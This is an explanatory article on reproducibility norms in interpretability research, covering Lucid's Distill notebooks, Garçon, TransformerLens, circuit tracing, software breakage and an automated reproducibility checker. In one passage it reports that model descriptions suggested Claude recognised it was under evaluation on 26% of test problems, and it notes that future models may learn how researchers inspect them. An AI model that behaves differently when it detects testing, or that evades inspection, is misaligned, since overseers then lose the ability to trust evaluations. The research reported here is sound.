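# Runnable notebooks and released code as a reproducibility norm in interpretability research

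## What did the Distill notebooks let a reader check?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, such as which inputs make a given part of a network respond and how those responses lead to the output. Its evidence is often a picture or measurement that a program produces from a trained network. A published figure shows the result but omits most of the program. In 2018, researchers at Google began to provide some of the missing code by releasing Colab notebooks for their articles in *Distill*, an online journal of interactive articles on machine learning. A Colab notebook is a document of text and code cells that readers can run on Google's machines through a browser, without installing anything.

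The Distill notebooks let a reader rerun an analysis with almost no effort. They also made replications and generalisation tests easier, but the reader still had to carry those out. People use the word "reproduce" for all three. A rerun uses the original code on the same model and data to see whether the same result comes out. A replication tests the same claim with an independent implementation or a new experiment, and a generalisation test checks whether a finding holds for other models, inputs or tasks. For example, suppose researchers claim that one part of a vision network responds to floppy ears. Running their notebook is a rerun, photographing some new dogs and measuring the response is a replication, and looking for a similar part in another network is a generalisation test.

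### When the notebooks appeared

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the first article, came out on 7 November 2017 without notebooks. Google Research's blog announcement of the same day, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes interactive figures but no code or notebooks. The GitHub repository of Lucid, Google's TensorFlow library for feature visualization, dates from 25 January 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

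The second article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), followed on 6 March. That day, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid and the notebooks in a blog post with the same title. They said readers could use the notebooks to reproduce the new article's figures: "Just open the notebook, click a button to run code".

The notebooks for *Feature Visualization*, the older article, seem to have come later still. An early copy of the README on the front page of Lucid's repository lists a tutorial and notebooks for *Building Blocks* but none for *Feature Visualization*; a later copy has a section for them. Neither copy is dated. At least two of the *Feature Visualization* notebooks install Lucid 0.0.5, and Safety CLI, a database of software packages, dates the later version 0.3.8 to 20 December 2018, so the notebooks probably appeared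 during 2018. The 2017 article's web page now links to Lucid, but the same list links to the March 2018 follow-up, so somebody edited it after publication.

### How feature visualization works

A feature visualization is an image optimised to make a chosen part of a vision network respond strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made theirs from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

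The procedure starts with an objective, a number that the program tries to increase. It usually involves activations, the numbers that parts of the network compute for a given input. A hidden layer of GoogLeNet has a block of activations with two spatial axes, x and y, and a channel axis, z. A channel is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The objective can be a single neuron, layer_n[x, y, z], or a whole channel, layer_n[:, :, z]. It can also be a class logit, pre_softmax[k], which is the network's raw score for class k before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The authors made most of their images with the channel objective. For classes they preferred logits, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes, though they say the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

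The program then changes the image while keeping the network fixed. It starts with random noise, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the image, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. In this plain form, the method produces mostly high-frequency noise that activates the network strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. The authors think the noise comes partly from strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink a layer's spatial grid and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

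One remedy is to describe the image differently. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the authors optimised the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies (the Fourier basis), scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy. This removes the correlation between positions but leaves the correlation between red, green and blue, which they measured in the training set and removed with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factorising a correlation matrix. The new description changes which direction counts as steepest, and so which peak of the objective the program climbs and how fast, but it does not move the peaks.

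The other remedy is to randomly transform the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small shifts, rotations and changes of size keep growing. Each step moves θ, the Fourier and colour coefficients, in a direction that increases f(T(g(θ))), where g converts the coefficients to pixels, T is a random transformation and f is the objective.

The authors published their settings in full. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step their program padded the image by 16 pixels, jittered it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05, rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, jittered it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding.

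### What the code adds to the recipe

That is much more detail than most methods sections offer, but a programmer working from it would still have to guess. For instance, the notation for the channel objective does not specify how to turn a whole grid of activations into one number. The documentation of Lucent, a later port of Lucid to PyTorch, defines the objective as the channel's mean activation. Lucent's reference pages also give a default standard deviation of 0.01 for the random starting pixels. Most of the objectives in Lucid's notebooks have names ending in "pre_relu", meaning that they target the value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, whereas the article's captions give only a layer and a unit.

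The diversity figures are a clearer case. To see whether a channel responds to several different things, the authors optimised a few images together and added a term that rewards differences between them. The article gives the formula for this term but not its weight, which controls how strongly the images are pushed apart. Lucid's diversity notebook sets the weight to 100, in a line that also specifies four images and channel 9 of layer mixed5a.

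The code also shows what some figure labels mean. One interactive figure in the article has sliders marked "Rotate (5°)" and "Scale (1.1×)". In Lucid's notebook on regularization, the same settings appear as constants that a reader can edit, and the code below them shows what they control. "Scale 1.1" means a random choice among 21 factors from about 0.91 to 1.1, and "Rotate 5" means any whole number of degrees from −5 to 5. For the final figure, however, the notebook uses a predefined set, standard_transforms, without listing its values, so a reader who wants to compare them with the published recipe has to open the library itself.

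The notebooks also don't match the article exactly. In several of them, the saved output stops at step 512, a fifth of the published 2,560. A reader who runs one of these as is gets a quicker version of the figure and has to change a setting to get the published one.

Lucid's design makes such changes easy. A single call, render_vis, takes a model and the name of a unit and returns an image. The user can change the objective, the image description (the "parameterization") or the transformations without touching the other two. Lucid's tutorial tests each piece of the article's advice this way. For unit 476 of layer mixed4a, the saved runs end with an objective of 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with a little jitter and 1,196 with a heavy set of transformations. The less constrained image activates the unit more, which fits the authors' view that the noise is a kind of cheating. For unit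 2 of the same layer, plain pixels reach 809 after 512 steps and the decorrelated Fourier description reaches 1,191, consistent with their remark that images develop faster that way. These are single runs from random starting points, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. A reader can check any other unit by repeating the comparison, which takes a minute or so of typing.

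*Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) shows how far a reader could get without the notebooks. This reimplementation spells out the frequency scaling, the colour matrix and a final squashing function that keeps pixel values valid. It defaults to 500 steps and much narrower rotations than the article's. It also adapts its frequency code from Lucid, so agreement with the article's results would be only partly a replication.

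### Running a notebook for *Feature Visualization*

Lucid's notebook on how neurons interact is short enough to follow from start to finish. It installs the library, loads GoogLeNet and names two channels, described in the code comments as "large fluffy" and "art". It optimises one image for each channel and a third for the sum of the two. In the saved run, the separate images score 791 and 1,147, and the joint image scores 1,273, about two-thirds of the separate scores added together. The joint image therefore does not activate both channels as strongly as their own images do. Ten more channels are commented out in the code. By enabling them, a reader can try 36 pairs, most of which presumably never appeared in the article.

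Because of restrictions on ImageNet, the notebook omits the real photographs that the article sets beside optimised images. The photographs activate the same unit as the optimised image, and comparing the two is the article's main safeguard against misreading an image. In one example, the optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, but more varied images and the photographs pointed to fur texture. A reader can regenerate the optimised image but must find other photographs to test an interpretation of it.

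The notebook does not reproduce the article's pictures of random directions (arbitrary mixtures of a layer's channels) either, because it draws a new direction each time. This is arguably an advantage. The authors state that they hand-picked the article's directions for interpretability, and they claim that random directions often look meaningful, though less often than single neurons do. A reader can run a small replication of that claim by drawing twenty new directions and counting how many look meaningful, which tests it better than reproducing the published pictures would.

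The notebook ends with a figure that morphs one channel's image into another's. The article explains in one sentence that the images share part of their description so that objects line up. In the code, six images each have their own Fourier component, plus six coarser layers, some shared by all the images and some by half of them. The article also mentions a small extra objective that keeps lower-layer activations similar, but the notebook's objective has no separate term for it. The authors write in the notebook that they hope to explain the trick in a later article, so for a while the code was the fullest account available.

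### Running a notebook for *Building Blocks*

*Building Blocks* combines feature visualization with other methods. Its basic tool is the semantic dictionary, which lists the channels that respond most strongly at a given position in a photograph and shows a feature visualization for each. The reader sees a picture of something like a floppy ear instead of an index number.

Lucid's semantic dictionary notebook loads GoogLeNet, runs a photograph of a dog and a cat through it, and reads the activations of layer mixed4d. At every position, it selects the four channels with the highest activations. It then fetches a grid of small images, one for each channel in the layer, cuts out the four it needs, and displays them above bars whose heights show the activations. Moving the pointer over the photograph changes which position is shown.

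The reader recomputes the activations, the ranking and the bars, and can do the same for their own photograph. The notebook downloads the small images ready-made from Google's servers, because making them takes a few hours on a GPU. A successful rerun therefore confirms that a certain channel is among the four most active at the dog's ear, but gives no evidence that the picture shown for that channel is what the optimisation produces. Anyone who doubts a picture can optimise an image for that channel with one line of Lucid and compare the two by eye, which is quick for one channel but slow for hundreds. "Floppy ear" is the authors' interpretation of the picture, which the notebook doesn't test.

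OpenAI, which came to help maintain Lucid, later took precomputation much further with Microscope, a website of ready-made images for every neuron in several vision models. OpenAI found visualising neurons tedious even with open code, and it built the site so that people could quickly look up the neurons behind a claim. Microscope makes inspection faster, but readers have to put more trust in images that somebody else computed.

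*Building Blocks* had five notebooks in Lucid's collection, covering semantic dictionaries, activation grids, spatial attribution, channel attribution and neuron groups. They ran in the browser until Colab dropped the TensorFlow version that Lucid needs. The authors attached notebooks directly to diagrams and described them as reference implementations, meaning working code that settles what the prose leaves open. A reader could use them to check, for example, how the article computed attribution, an estimate of how much a part of the network contributed to an output. The basic rule is to multiply a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it. For attribution to positions in the image, the authors also cancelled the checkerboard patterns and changed how gradients pass through max pooling, sharing them among inputs in proportion to activation, where the standard rule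 gives everything to the largest. The article describes these changes in a side note. A programmer who implemented only the basic rule would get a noisier picture and might wrongly conclude that the figure fails to reproduce. The code prevents this mistake, but it cannot show that the rule measures contribution correctly, and the authors doubted that attribution methods in general do so.

### Beyond GoogLeNet

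Both articles use one network, GoogLeNet, which *Building Blocks* chose because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though it could not explain why. A reader who reruns the notebooks on GoogLeNet therefore cannot learn whether the methods work on other networks. From version 0.3, released by December 2018, Lucid's model collection offered 27 vision models through the same interface. The collection's example notebook loads InceptionV4, a later network, and visualises a unit with the same call that the tutorial uses for GoogLeNet, changing only the model and the layer name.

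A reader could test whether feature visualization generalised to another network by editing two lines of code. Semantic dictionaries took more work, because Google supplied the grids of small images only for GoogLeNet, and making new ones took hours of GPU time. The authors warned in the notebook that the result might also be less readable, because meaningful ideas in other networks may not correspond to single channels. For those cases, they suggested neuron groups, which combine channels that respond together.

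## How did the practice reach TransformerLens and later tools?

Lucid's notebooks suited GoogLeNet, which is small enough to run on the single machine Colab provides. By 2021 the largest language models needed many machines, and the companies that trained them often kept the trained weights private. The practice of using notebooks spread to language models partly through a tool that Anthropic built for its own staff and did not release.

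### Garçon

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the tool in *Garcon* on 22 December 2021. Researchers usually study a small language model by loading it in a notebook and using hooks, which are functions attached to named points in the model to read or change the activations there. This stops working when a model occupies GPUs in several machines, because the notebook runs on only one. Anthropic's researchers saw no obvious way to extend the workflow to such models.

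Garçon keeps the model on a server and lets the notebook connect to it. The model has named "probe points", such as layers.4.mlp.post_activation for the neurons of layer 4. The researcher writes a short function, picks a probe point and sends the function to the server. During the run, the function receives the activation at that point, and the model continues with whatever value the function returns, or with the original if it returns nothing. Researchers can use this to set one neuron to zero and see how much the output depends on it. Garçon moves the data between machines, so the researcher writes the same few lines whether the model runs on one GPU or hundreds.

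Running the function next to the model also greatly reduces network traffic. Anthropic's researchers often wanted to know which words activate a neuron most, so they ran up to millions of training texts through a model. A function on the server can keep a running top ten for each neuron, whereas sending every activation back to the notebook would have been orders of magnitude slower.

Anthropic came to use Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. The code was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on the company's own model code and infrastructure. Elhage and colleagues noted this when they invited other laboratories to contact them about building something similar. They published a description of the interface but no runnable code.

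### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, who co-authored Garçon, left Anthropic and tried to do independent research. In *Transformer Lens*, the early documentation for TransformerLens, he writes that he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good free software for using and training language models, but very little for examining their internals. In 2022 he wrote a library for this called EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens. He wanted as little delay as possible between thinking of an experiment and seeing the result, and he wanted people outside the big companies to be able to join the field with a small model and a Colab notebook.

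In the TransformerLens README, Nanda says that Garçon's interface heavily inspired the library's core features, and he credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garçon. He does not mention Lucid there, although TransformerLens has much in common with it. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* opens in Colab so that readers can run all the code themselves, much as Lucid's notebooks did. Both libraries also let a user move an analysis to another model by changing the model's name. These similarities could easily have arisen separately, since Colab was the obvious free option and researchers generally want to compare models.

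Olah also links Lucid and Garçon, having worked on both. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Nanda recalls his surprise when work on image models by Olah and collaborators at OpenAI showed that people could interpret neurons. The vision research evidently drew him towards the field, but that is weaker evidence about where his software's design came from.

TransformerLens' *Getting Started* warns that the model code is hard to read because a single implementation has to support many slightly different models. Nanda therefore wrote a separate, simpler version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with public weights, for people who wanted to see how the parts fit together.

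### A patching experiment, step by step

A TransformerLens user can attach a hook to any named point in a model. They can also call run_with_cache, which runs the model on a text and returns the output and the activations, stored by name. Activation patching uses both to copy an activation from one run into another and see how much of a behaviour it restores.

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know where a model keeps track of who receives a gift. The clean prompt is "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The corrupted prompt replaces "Ben gave" with "Anna gave", so the correct continuation becomes "Ben". The metric is the model's logit for "Anna" minus its logit for "Ben".

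The researcher runs the clean prompt, gets a score of 3 and saves the activations in the cache. The corrupted prompt scores −1. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again with a hook at one point, say the output of the attention part of layer 8 at the last word. (Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text.) The hook replaces the activation there with the saved one from the clean run, and the score rises to 2. The patch has restored

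(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

of the gap between the two runs. The activation at that point therefore carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and word and plot the results as a grid. The fractions in such a grid need not add up to one, because the same information may pass through several points on its way to the output.

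To rerun this experiment, a reader needs the name of the model, the two prompts, the hook point (including the position in the text) and the metric. These details are short enough to print in a paper, and the experiment takes only a few lines of TransformerLens code. Changing any of these details can change the result. If the reader used probabilities over only the two names instead of logits, the three scores would become about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the same patch would restore nine-tenths of the gap. The library version can matter too, because TransformerLens 3.0 loads models differently by default.

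The library also made it easier to check work that Anthropic had done with private tools. The TransformerLens gallery links to a Colab notebook in which Connor Kissane partially replicates Anthropic's study of induction heads. These are attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. According to Nanda in the AXRP interview, Anthropic's team found them in every model of this type they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. With a notebook, people outside Anthropic could look for them in small public models.

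### Circuit tracing on open-weight models

Patching tests one suspected location at a time, so researchers must first decide where to look. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that identifies candidate locations automatically, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The method is meant to find a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

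Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *circuit-tracer*. It uses transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to predict the output of a model's neuron layers (MLPs) from their input. A transcoder has many more features than the layer has inputs, but only a few are active at once, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, the program holds the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from that run. Each feature's input then depends linearly on the features before it, so the program can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to later ones. It produces an attribution graph that connects the words of the prompt, through the features, to the predicted next word. "Error nodes" in the graph represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

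Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the public release of a library, circuit-tracer, with a demo notebook and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models. The tools work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The notebook has worked examples from two small ones, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during a fellowship at Anthropic. By default it builds on TransformerLens, so the same hooks work in both.

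A reader can use the release without programming. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how visitors to Neuronpedia can type a prompt and get a graph for Gemma-2-2B a few seconds later. The URL of an annotated graph records which features its author selected, so another person can open the same circuit and test it. In the library, the test takes one line of code that specifies a layer, a position, a feature and a new value. For example, Hanna and colleagues use the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and set feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at one position to get the model's new predictions. If a feature's label is right, changing the feature should change the prediction in the way the label suggests.

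### What the replications found

The company Goodfire tried the method on a problem with a partly known answer. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own transcoders on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote its own code to build and prune the graphs, borrowing only the display software from Anthropic. The study therefore replicates the method and also tests whether it generalises, since Anthropic had traced circuits in a different model.

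The results partly matched the earlier study's. Several influential features promoted larger numbers, and one promoted years above about 15 while strongly suppressing those below. But the feature with the largest effect on one of the likely answers promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. A third ranked 14th of 137 features by influence even though it promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire's researchers had selected features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many, and they suspect that more prompts would give a cleaner circuit. Their way of measuring a feature's effect may also suit neurons better than transcoder features. The study therefore supports the view that circuit tracing finds relevant parts, but it doesn't settle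 how faithfully the features describe what GPT-2 does.

Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind pooled their results. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications confirmed many of the original findings. For instance, when Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas activate first, followed by features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The behaviours were often less interesting than those in Haiku, because the models were smaller and weaker.

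Some of the original researchers took part, so this was only partly an outside check. But EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written separate implementations, and the joint report openly describes problems with the method that researchers could find using open-weight models alone. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show no helix, only features that resemble entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can break up such geometric structures even when they reproduce a model's outputs well. They also found that error nodes blocked the path they wanted to follow in many graphs.

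The range of open models has grown since then. In January 2026, version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer added an alternative to TransformerLens that, according to Neuronpedia, removed the restriction to a fixed list of models. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) presents a faster tool with 34 standard hook points, named the same in GPT-2 and far newer models. Goodfire has adapted the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, to collect activations in a single overnight run. Outsiders who can pay for the GPUs can now also solve Garçon's original problem of reading a model too big for one machine.

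### Results on closed models

Outside readers cannot run Claude themselves, whatever their budget, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. Neuronpedia displays the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from the 2025 papers, and visitors can click through them, but they cannot generate new graphs or change a feature and see how the answer changes. They have to trust that Anthropic's program produced the graphs correctly and that the chosen prompts are typical, whereas readers of a *Distill* notebook could generate a new image if they doubted the one provided.

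Anthropic's 2026 releases have the same gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was under evaluation on 26% of the problems. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for several open models. Outsiders can use these to study how often the descriptions invent details, a fault Anthropic acknowledges, but they cannot reproduce the 26% figure.

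Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) followed in July. Its method finds activity patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word later. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a "spider" pattern appears before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. Anthropic published code for the core method and a demonstration on open-weight models, and it invited outside comment. Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). A successful replication on another model makes the Claude result more believable because it shows that the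 effect exists elsewhere, but it can't show whether the Claude experiments had a bug or how many prompts failed.

Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability* that the company publishes interpretability research because it wants more people to work on the subject before models become too capable. Publishing is risky because future models may learn from the papers how researchers inspect them, but Anthropic has mostly chosen to publish so far. Ameisen thought that explaining how to build stronger models would work against the same goal. He added that more senior people make these decisions, so this is one employee's account of the policy. Nanda made a similar distinction in the AXRP interview, shortly before he joined DeepMind. He was very wary of publishing work that could help improve the most advanced models, but more relaxed about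 publishing work on circuits in small ones. He worried that Anthropic's paper on induction heads might already have inspired a competing model design.

The podcast's hosts were not fully satisfied. One of them, Vibhu Sapra, complained that laboratories now publish blog posts instead of papers, and asked about releasing weights, data and lessons from training. He pointed out that many people had asked for GPT-4's weights when OpenAI retired it. He did not develop this into an argument, but the question is a good one, because Ameisen's objection concerns knowledge of how to build better models, and a retired model's weights probably reveal less of that than a training recipe would. Releasing the weights would let outsiders rerun the published experiments, but it would also let anyone strip out the model's safeguards, and a company cannot undo that after release.

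Garçon could be the basis for a compromise in which outside researchers send hooks to a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic would have to restrict what they could send, because Garçon accepts arbitrary Python code and lets users read the model's parameters.

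## Does released interpretability code still run and give the same numbers?

People can rerun an experiment on an open-weight model only while the code still runs. The Distill notebooks stopped running in Colab in August 2022, a little over four years after Google released the first one.

### How the Distill notebooks broke

The notebooks fixed the version of Lucid but not the version of TensorFlow, the Google library that Lucid uses to run the network. For example, *Activation Grids*, one of the *Building Blocks* notebooks, installs Lucid 0.3.8. Installing Lucid did not install TensorFlow, because the ordinary and GPU editions were separate packages and requiring one could clash with a copy the user already had. The notebooks therefore ran on whatever version of TensorFlow Colab supplied.

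In 2018, Colab's default version of TensorFlow was version 1. Version 2 removed or moved many of the functions Lucid needs, including `tf.Session` and `tf.placeholder`, which *Activation Grids* calls directly. Once Colab made version 2 the default, Lucid's volunteer maintainers advised readers to add `%tensorflow_version 1.x` before importing TensorFlow. That worked until 11 August 2022, when Google "Removed support for TensorFlow 1", according to Google Colab's *Release notes* (2025).

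After that, the extra line produced an error. Reza_shafiloo asked for help with a course notebook that had failed this way in *Tensorflow 1 is unsupported in Colab*. Another user suggested installing TensorFlow 1.15 by hand, which worked for some people but not others. In December 2022 Colab moved to Python 3.8, but TensorFlow 1.15 only supports Python up to 3.7. By the time Antonello reported a similar problem in *Issues with C3_W4_Lab_3_Saliency*, Colab had reached Python 3.12 and only printed a notice that the command "has no effect". The notebook kept running, then crashed while importing another library.

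At least one cell in Lucid's tutorial had a separate fault. It makes its list of rotation angles by adding ranges, as in `range(-10,10) + range(-5,5)`. This works in Python 2, which Lucid's notebooks originally used, but causes an error in Python 3. Google finished removing Python 2 from Colab in March 2022, so by then the tutorial's test of heavy transformations would have failed even with TensorFlow 1.

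In January 2023 a user called ercaronte submitted changes to make Lucid work with TensorFlow 2 and Colab. The submission is still open on TensorFlow's *Pull requests* page for Lucid, but nobody can merge it because the repository has been archived and read-only since 10 April 2024. Readers can instead use a modified copy of Lucid for TensorFlow 2, or run Lucid 0.3.8 on a personal computer with Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.15. But the links in *Building Blocks* lead to the original notebooks, so a reader who clicks one gets an error and has to find these alternatives independently.

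### What Lucent preserves

Lucent, the PyTorch port, preserves the method but only some of the notebooks. In *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!*, Lieberum credits Lim Swee Kiat with the original port and himself with the documentation and further development. Lucent's *Notebook Library* includes two of the four notebooks that accompany *Feature Visualization*, those on diversity and on how neurons interact. It includes only one of the five for *Building Blocks*, on activation grids, and lacks those on semantic dictionaries, neuron groups and both kinds of attribution. The attribution notebooks are probably the greatest loss, because they contained the corrections that a programmer working from the article could easily overlook.

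Running Lucent is also not quite the same as rerunning Lucid. Lucent's opening README example optimises "mixed4a:476", while Lucid's tutorial uses "mixed4a_pre_relu:476". Anyone comparing the scores would first have to check whether the two names refer to the same value.

Lucent has also had compatibility problems. Between December 2022 and August 2025, Colab went through five new versions of Python and moved from PyTorch 1.13 to 2.8. At some point Lucent stopped working with the default versions of PyTorch and kornia, an image-processing library it uses.

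### How an update can change numbers without an error

A crash is at least easy to notice. After some updates every cell still runs, but the numbers are different.

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, made such a change by introducing a new way to load models, TransformerBridge (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The old loader, HookedTransformer, put every model's weights into the library's own implementation of a transformer. Any difference between that implementation and the one on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, could cause a bug. TransformerBridge avoids this by keeping the Hugging Face implementation and attaching hooks to it.

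By default, HookedTransformer also rewrote the weights to make the model's internals easier to analyse, without changing its predictions. It multiplied the learned scaling factors of each normalisation layer into the weights of the next layer ("folding") and subtracted averages that don't affect the predictions ("centring"). TransformerBridge does neither unless the user asks for it.

Centring is easiest to see in the unembedding, the matrix W that turns the model's final internal vector into one logit per token. If an attention head adds a vector v to that internal vector, then, leaving aside the final normalisation, it contributes

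ℓ_j = Σ_i v_i W_ij

to the logit of token j. Centring subtracts from each row of W its mean over all tokens, so the contribution becomes ℓ_j minus the head's mean contribution to all tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a head contributes 5, 3 and 1 to their logits. The mean is 3, so after centring the contributions are 2, 0 and −2. The first is still 2 more than the second and 4 more than the third. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so centring doesn't change the probabilities. If nothing else contributed to the logits, the probabilities would be about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 both before and after centring.

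Claims based on the raw contributions, however, can change. With the raw weights, the head adds 1 to the third token's logit, so it seems to promote that token slightly. After centring, the head seems to suppress it. Centring can also change how heads rank. Suppose another head contributes 4, 0 and −1, which become 3, −1 and −2 after centring. The first head contributes more to the first token than this head does before centring (5 against 4), but less afterwards (2 against 3).

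Researchers call this kind of measurement direct logit attribution, and the TransformerLens migration guide lists it as an analysis that may depend on the old processing. Reproducing a published claim that a head adds a certain amount to a token's logit, or lowers it, therefore requires the same processing. The guide gives the same warning about any analysis of activations in the processed coordinates. That would include a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) if someone trained it with one loader and applied it with the other. The patching experiment with Anna and Ben would give the same answer with either loader because its metric is a difference between two logits.

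The old processing can change an attention head's measured importance even when the metric is a logit difference. It also moved a constant, the value bias, out of each head and into a term shared by the whole layer. Setting a head's output to zero therefore removes the constant if the weights are raw, but not if they are processed.

Old code that still calls HookedTransformer keeps the old processing. People who switch to the recommended loader, or use it to rewrite a published analysis, risk getting different numbers, but they can restore the old behaviour by calling enable_compatibility_mode() after loading the model. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. After that, notebooks that use it and install the latest TransformerLens will crash.

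### What happened when researchers checked 30 projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Ten were human-written repositories for research papers, including the one for ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. AI agents produced the other twenty. In ten of these, the agent tried to repeat a known finding, such as how GPT-2 completes a year. In the other ten, it investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

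The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is itself an AI agent, built on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It goes through a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three groups:

- **Coherence.** The conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the authors justify their choices and report statistical uncertainty. For the AI-written projects, the evaluator also checks whether the agent did what its instructions asked.
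- **Reproducibility.** Each block of code runs, computes what the description says, doesn't duplicate another block and serves the project's goal. A fresh session of the model then tries to get the results again from the plan and code, without seeing the original report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which have to agree within 5%.
- **Generalizability.** The finding holds for at least one new model and one new input, and any new method works on a similar task. The evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input.

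More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

The first figure reflects a strict standard, so it doesn't mean that almost nothing reproduces. One failed item was enough for an overall failure, and duplicated code counted as a failed item even if the results were right. Human judges agreed with the evaluator about duplication in only 30–40% of cases. AI agents often hit an error early in a notebook and fixed it in a later block, which may also have counted against them. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and failed an item if any run failed it. More items passed when they used a majority vote instead.

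Human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, slightly more than the AI agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). Bai and colleagues report the failure rate of over 90% only for all three groups together, but it means that at least 28 of the 30 repositories failed some reproducibility check, including at least eight of the ten human-written ones. The clearest difference between people and AI agents was in statistics, where six of the ten human-written repositories and none of the twenty AI-written projects passed the item on reporting uncertainty.

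The failures varied widely. In the repository for Prakash and colleagues' work on how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe, one notebook would not open because the file lacked closing brackets. The repository for Gandikota and colleagues' work on erasing concepts from a model was missing the scripts for the paper's tests of whether the erased knowledge could still be detected inside the model or recovered by an attack. The authors may since have fixed these problems, and neither shows that a published result is wrong.

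A less obvious problem appeared in an AI agent's project on how a model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits of its proposed circuit and those of the full model. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. An exact rerun would presumably have given 0.66 again and not revealed the discrepancy, which the human judge missed.

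In another project, on how models represent uncertainty, the human judge criticised the AI agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without explanation. The code switched models only when the intended one failed to load, so a reader whose download succeeded could run the same code and analyse a different model from the agent's without noticing.

### How reliable is the automated check?

Human judges applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those and reported 51 that the judges had not. An appendix to the paper gives an average of 4.57 issues found only by the agent per project, which would total about 137, so the figure of 51 may depend on how issues are counted.

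MechEvalAgent agreed with the judges 86.4% of the time for the AI replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Some of this agreement is expected by chance because most items pass. Two evaluators who each passed three quarters of the items at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also tested one version of the evaluator that saw only the final report and another that saw the code but could not run it. Agreement with the human judges dropped to about 45% on average, mainly because both versions marked too many items as failed. Some of that drop was inevitable, since nobody can confirm that code runs without running it. But the result suggests that an AI reviewer that can't run the code will raise many false alarms.

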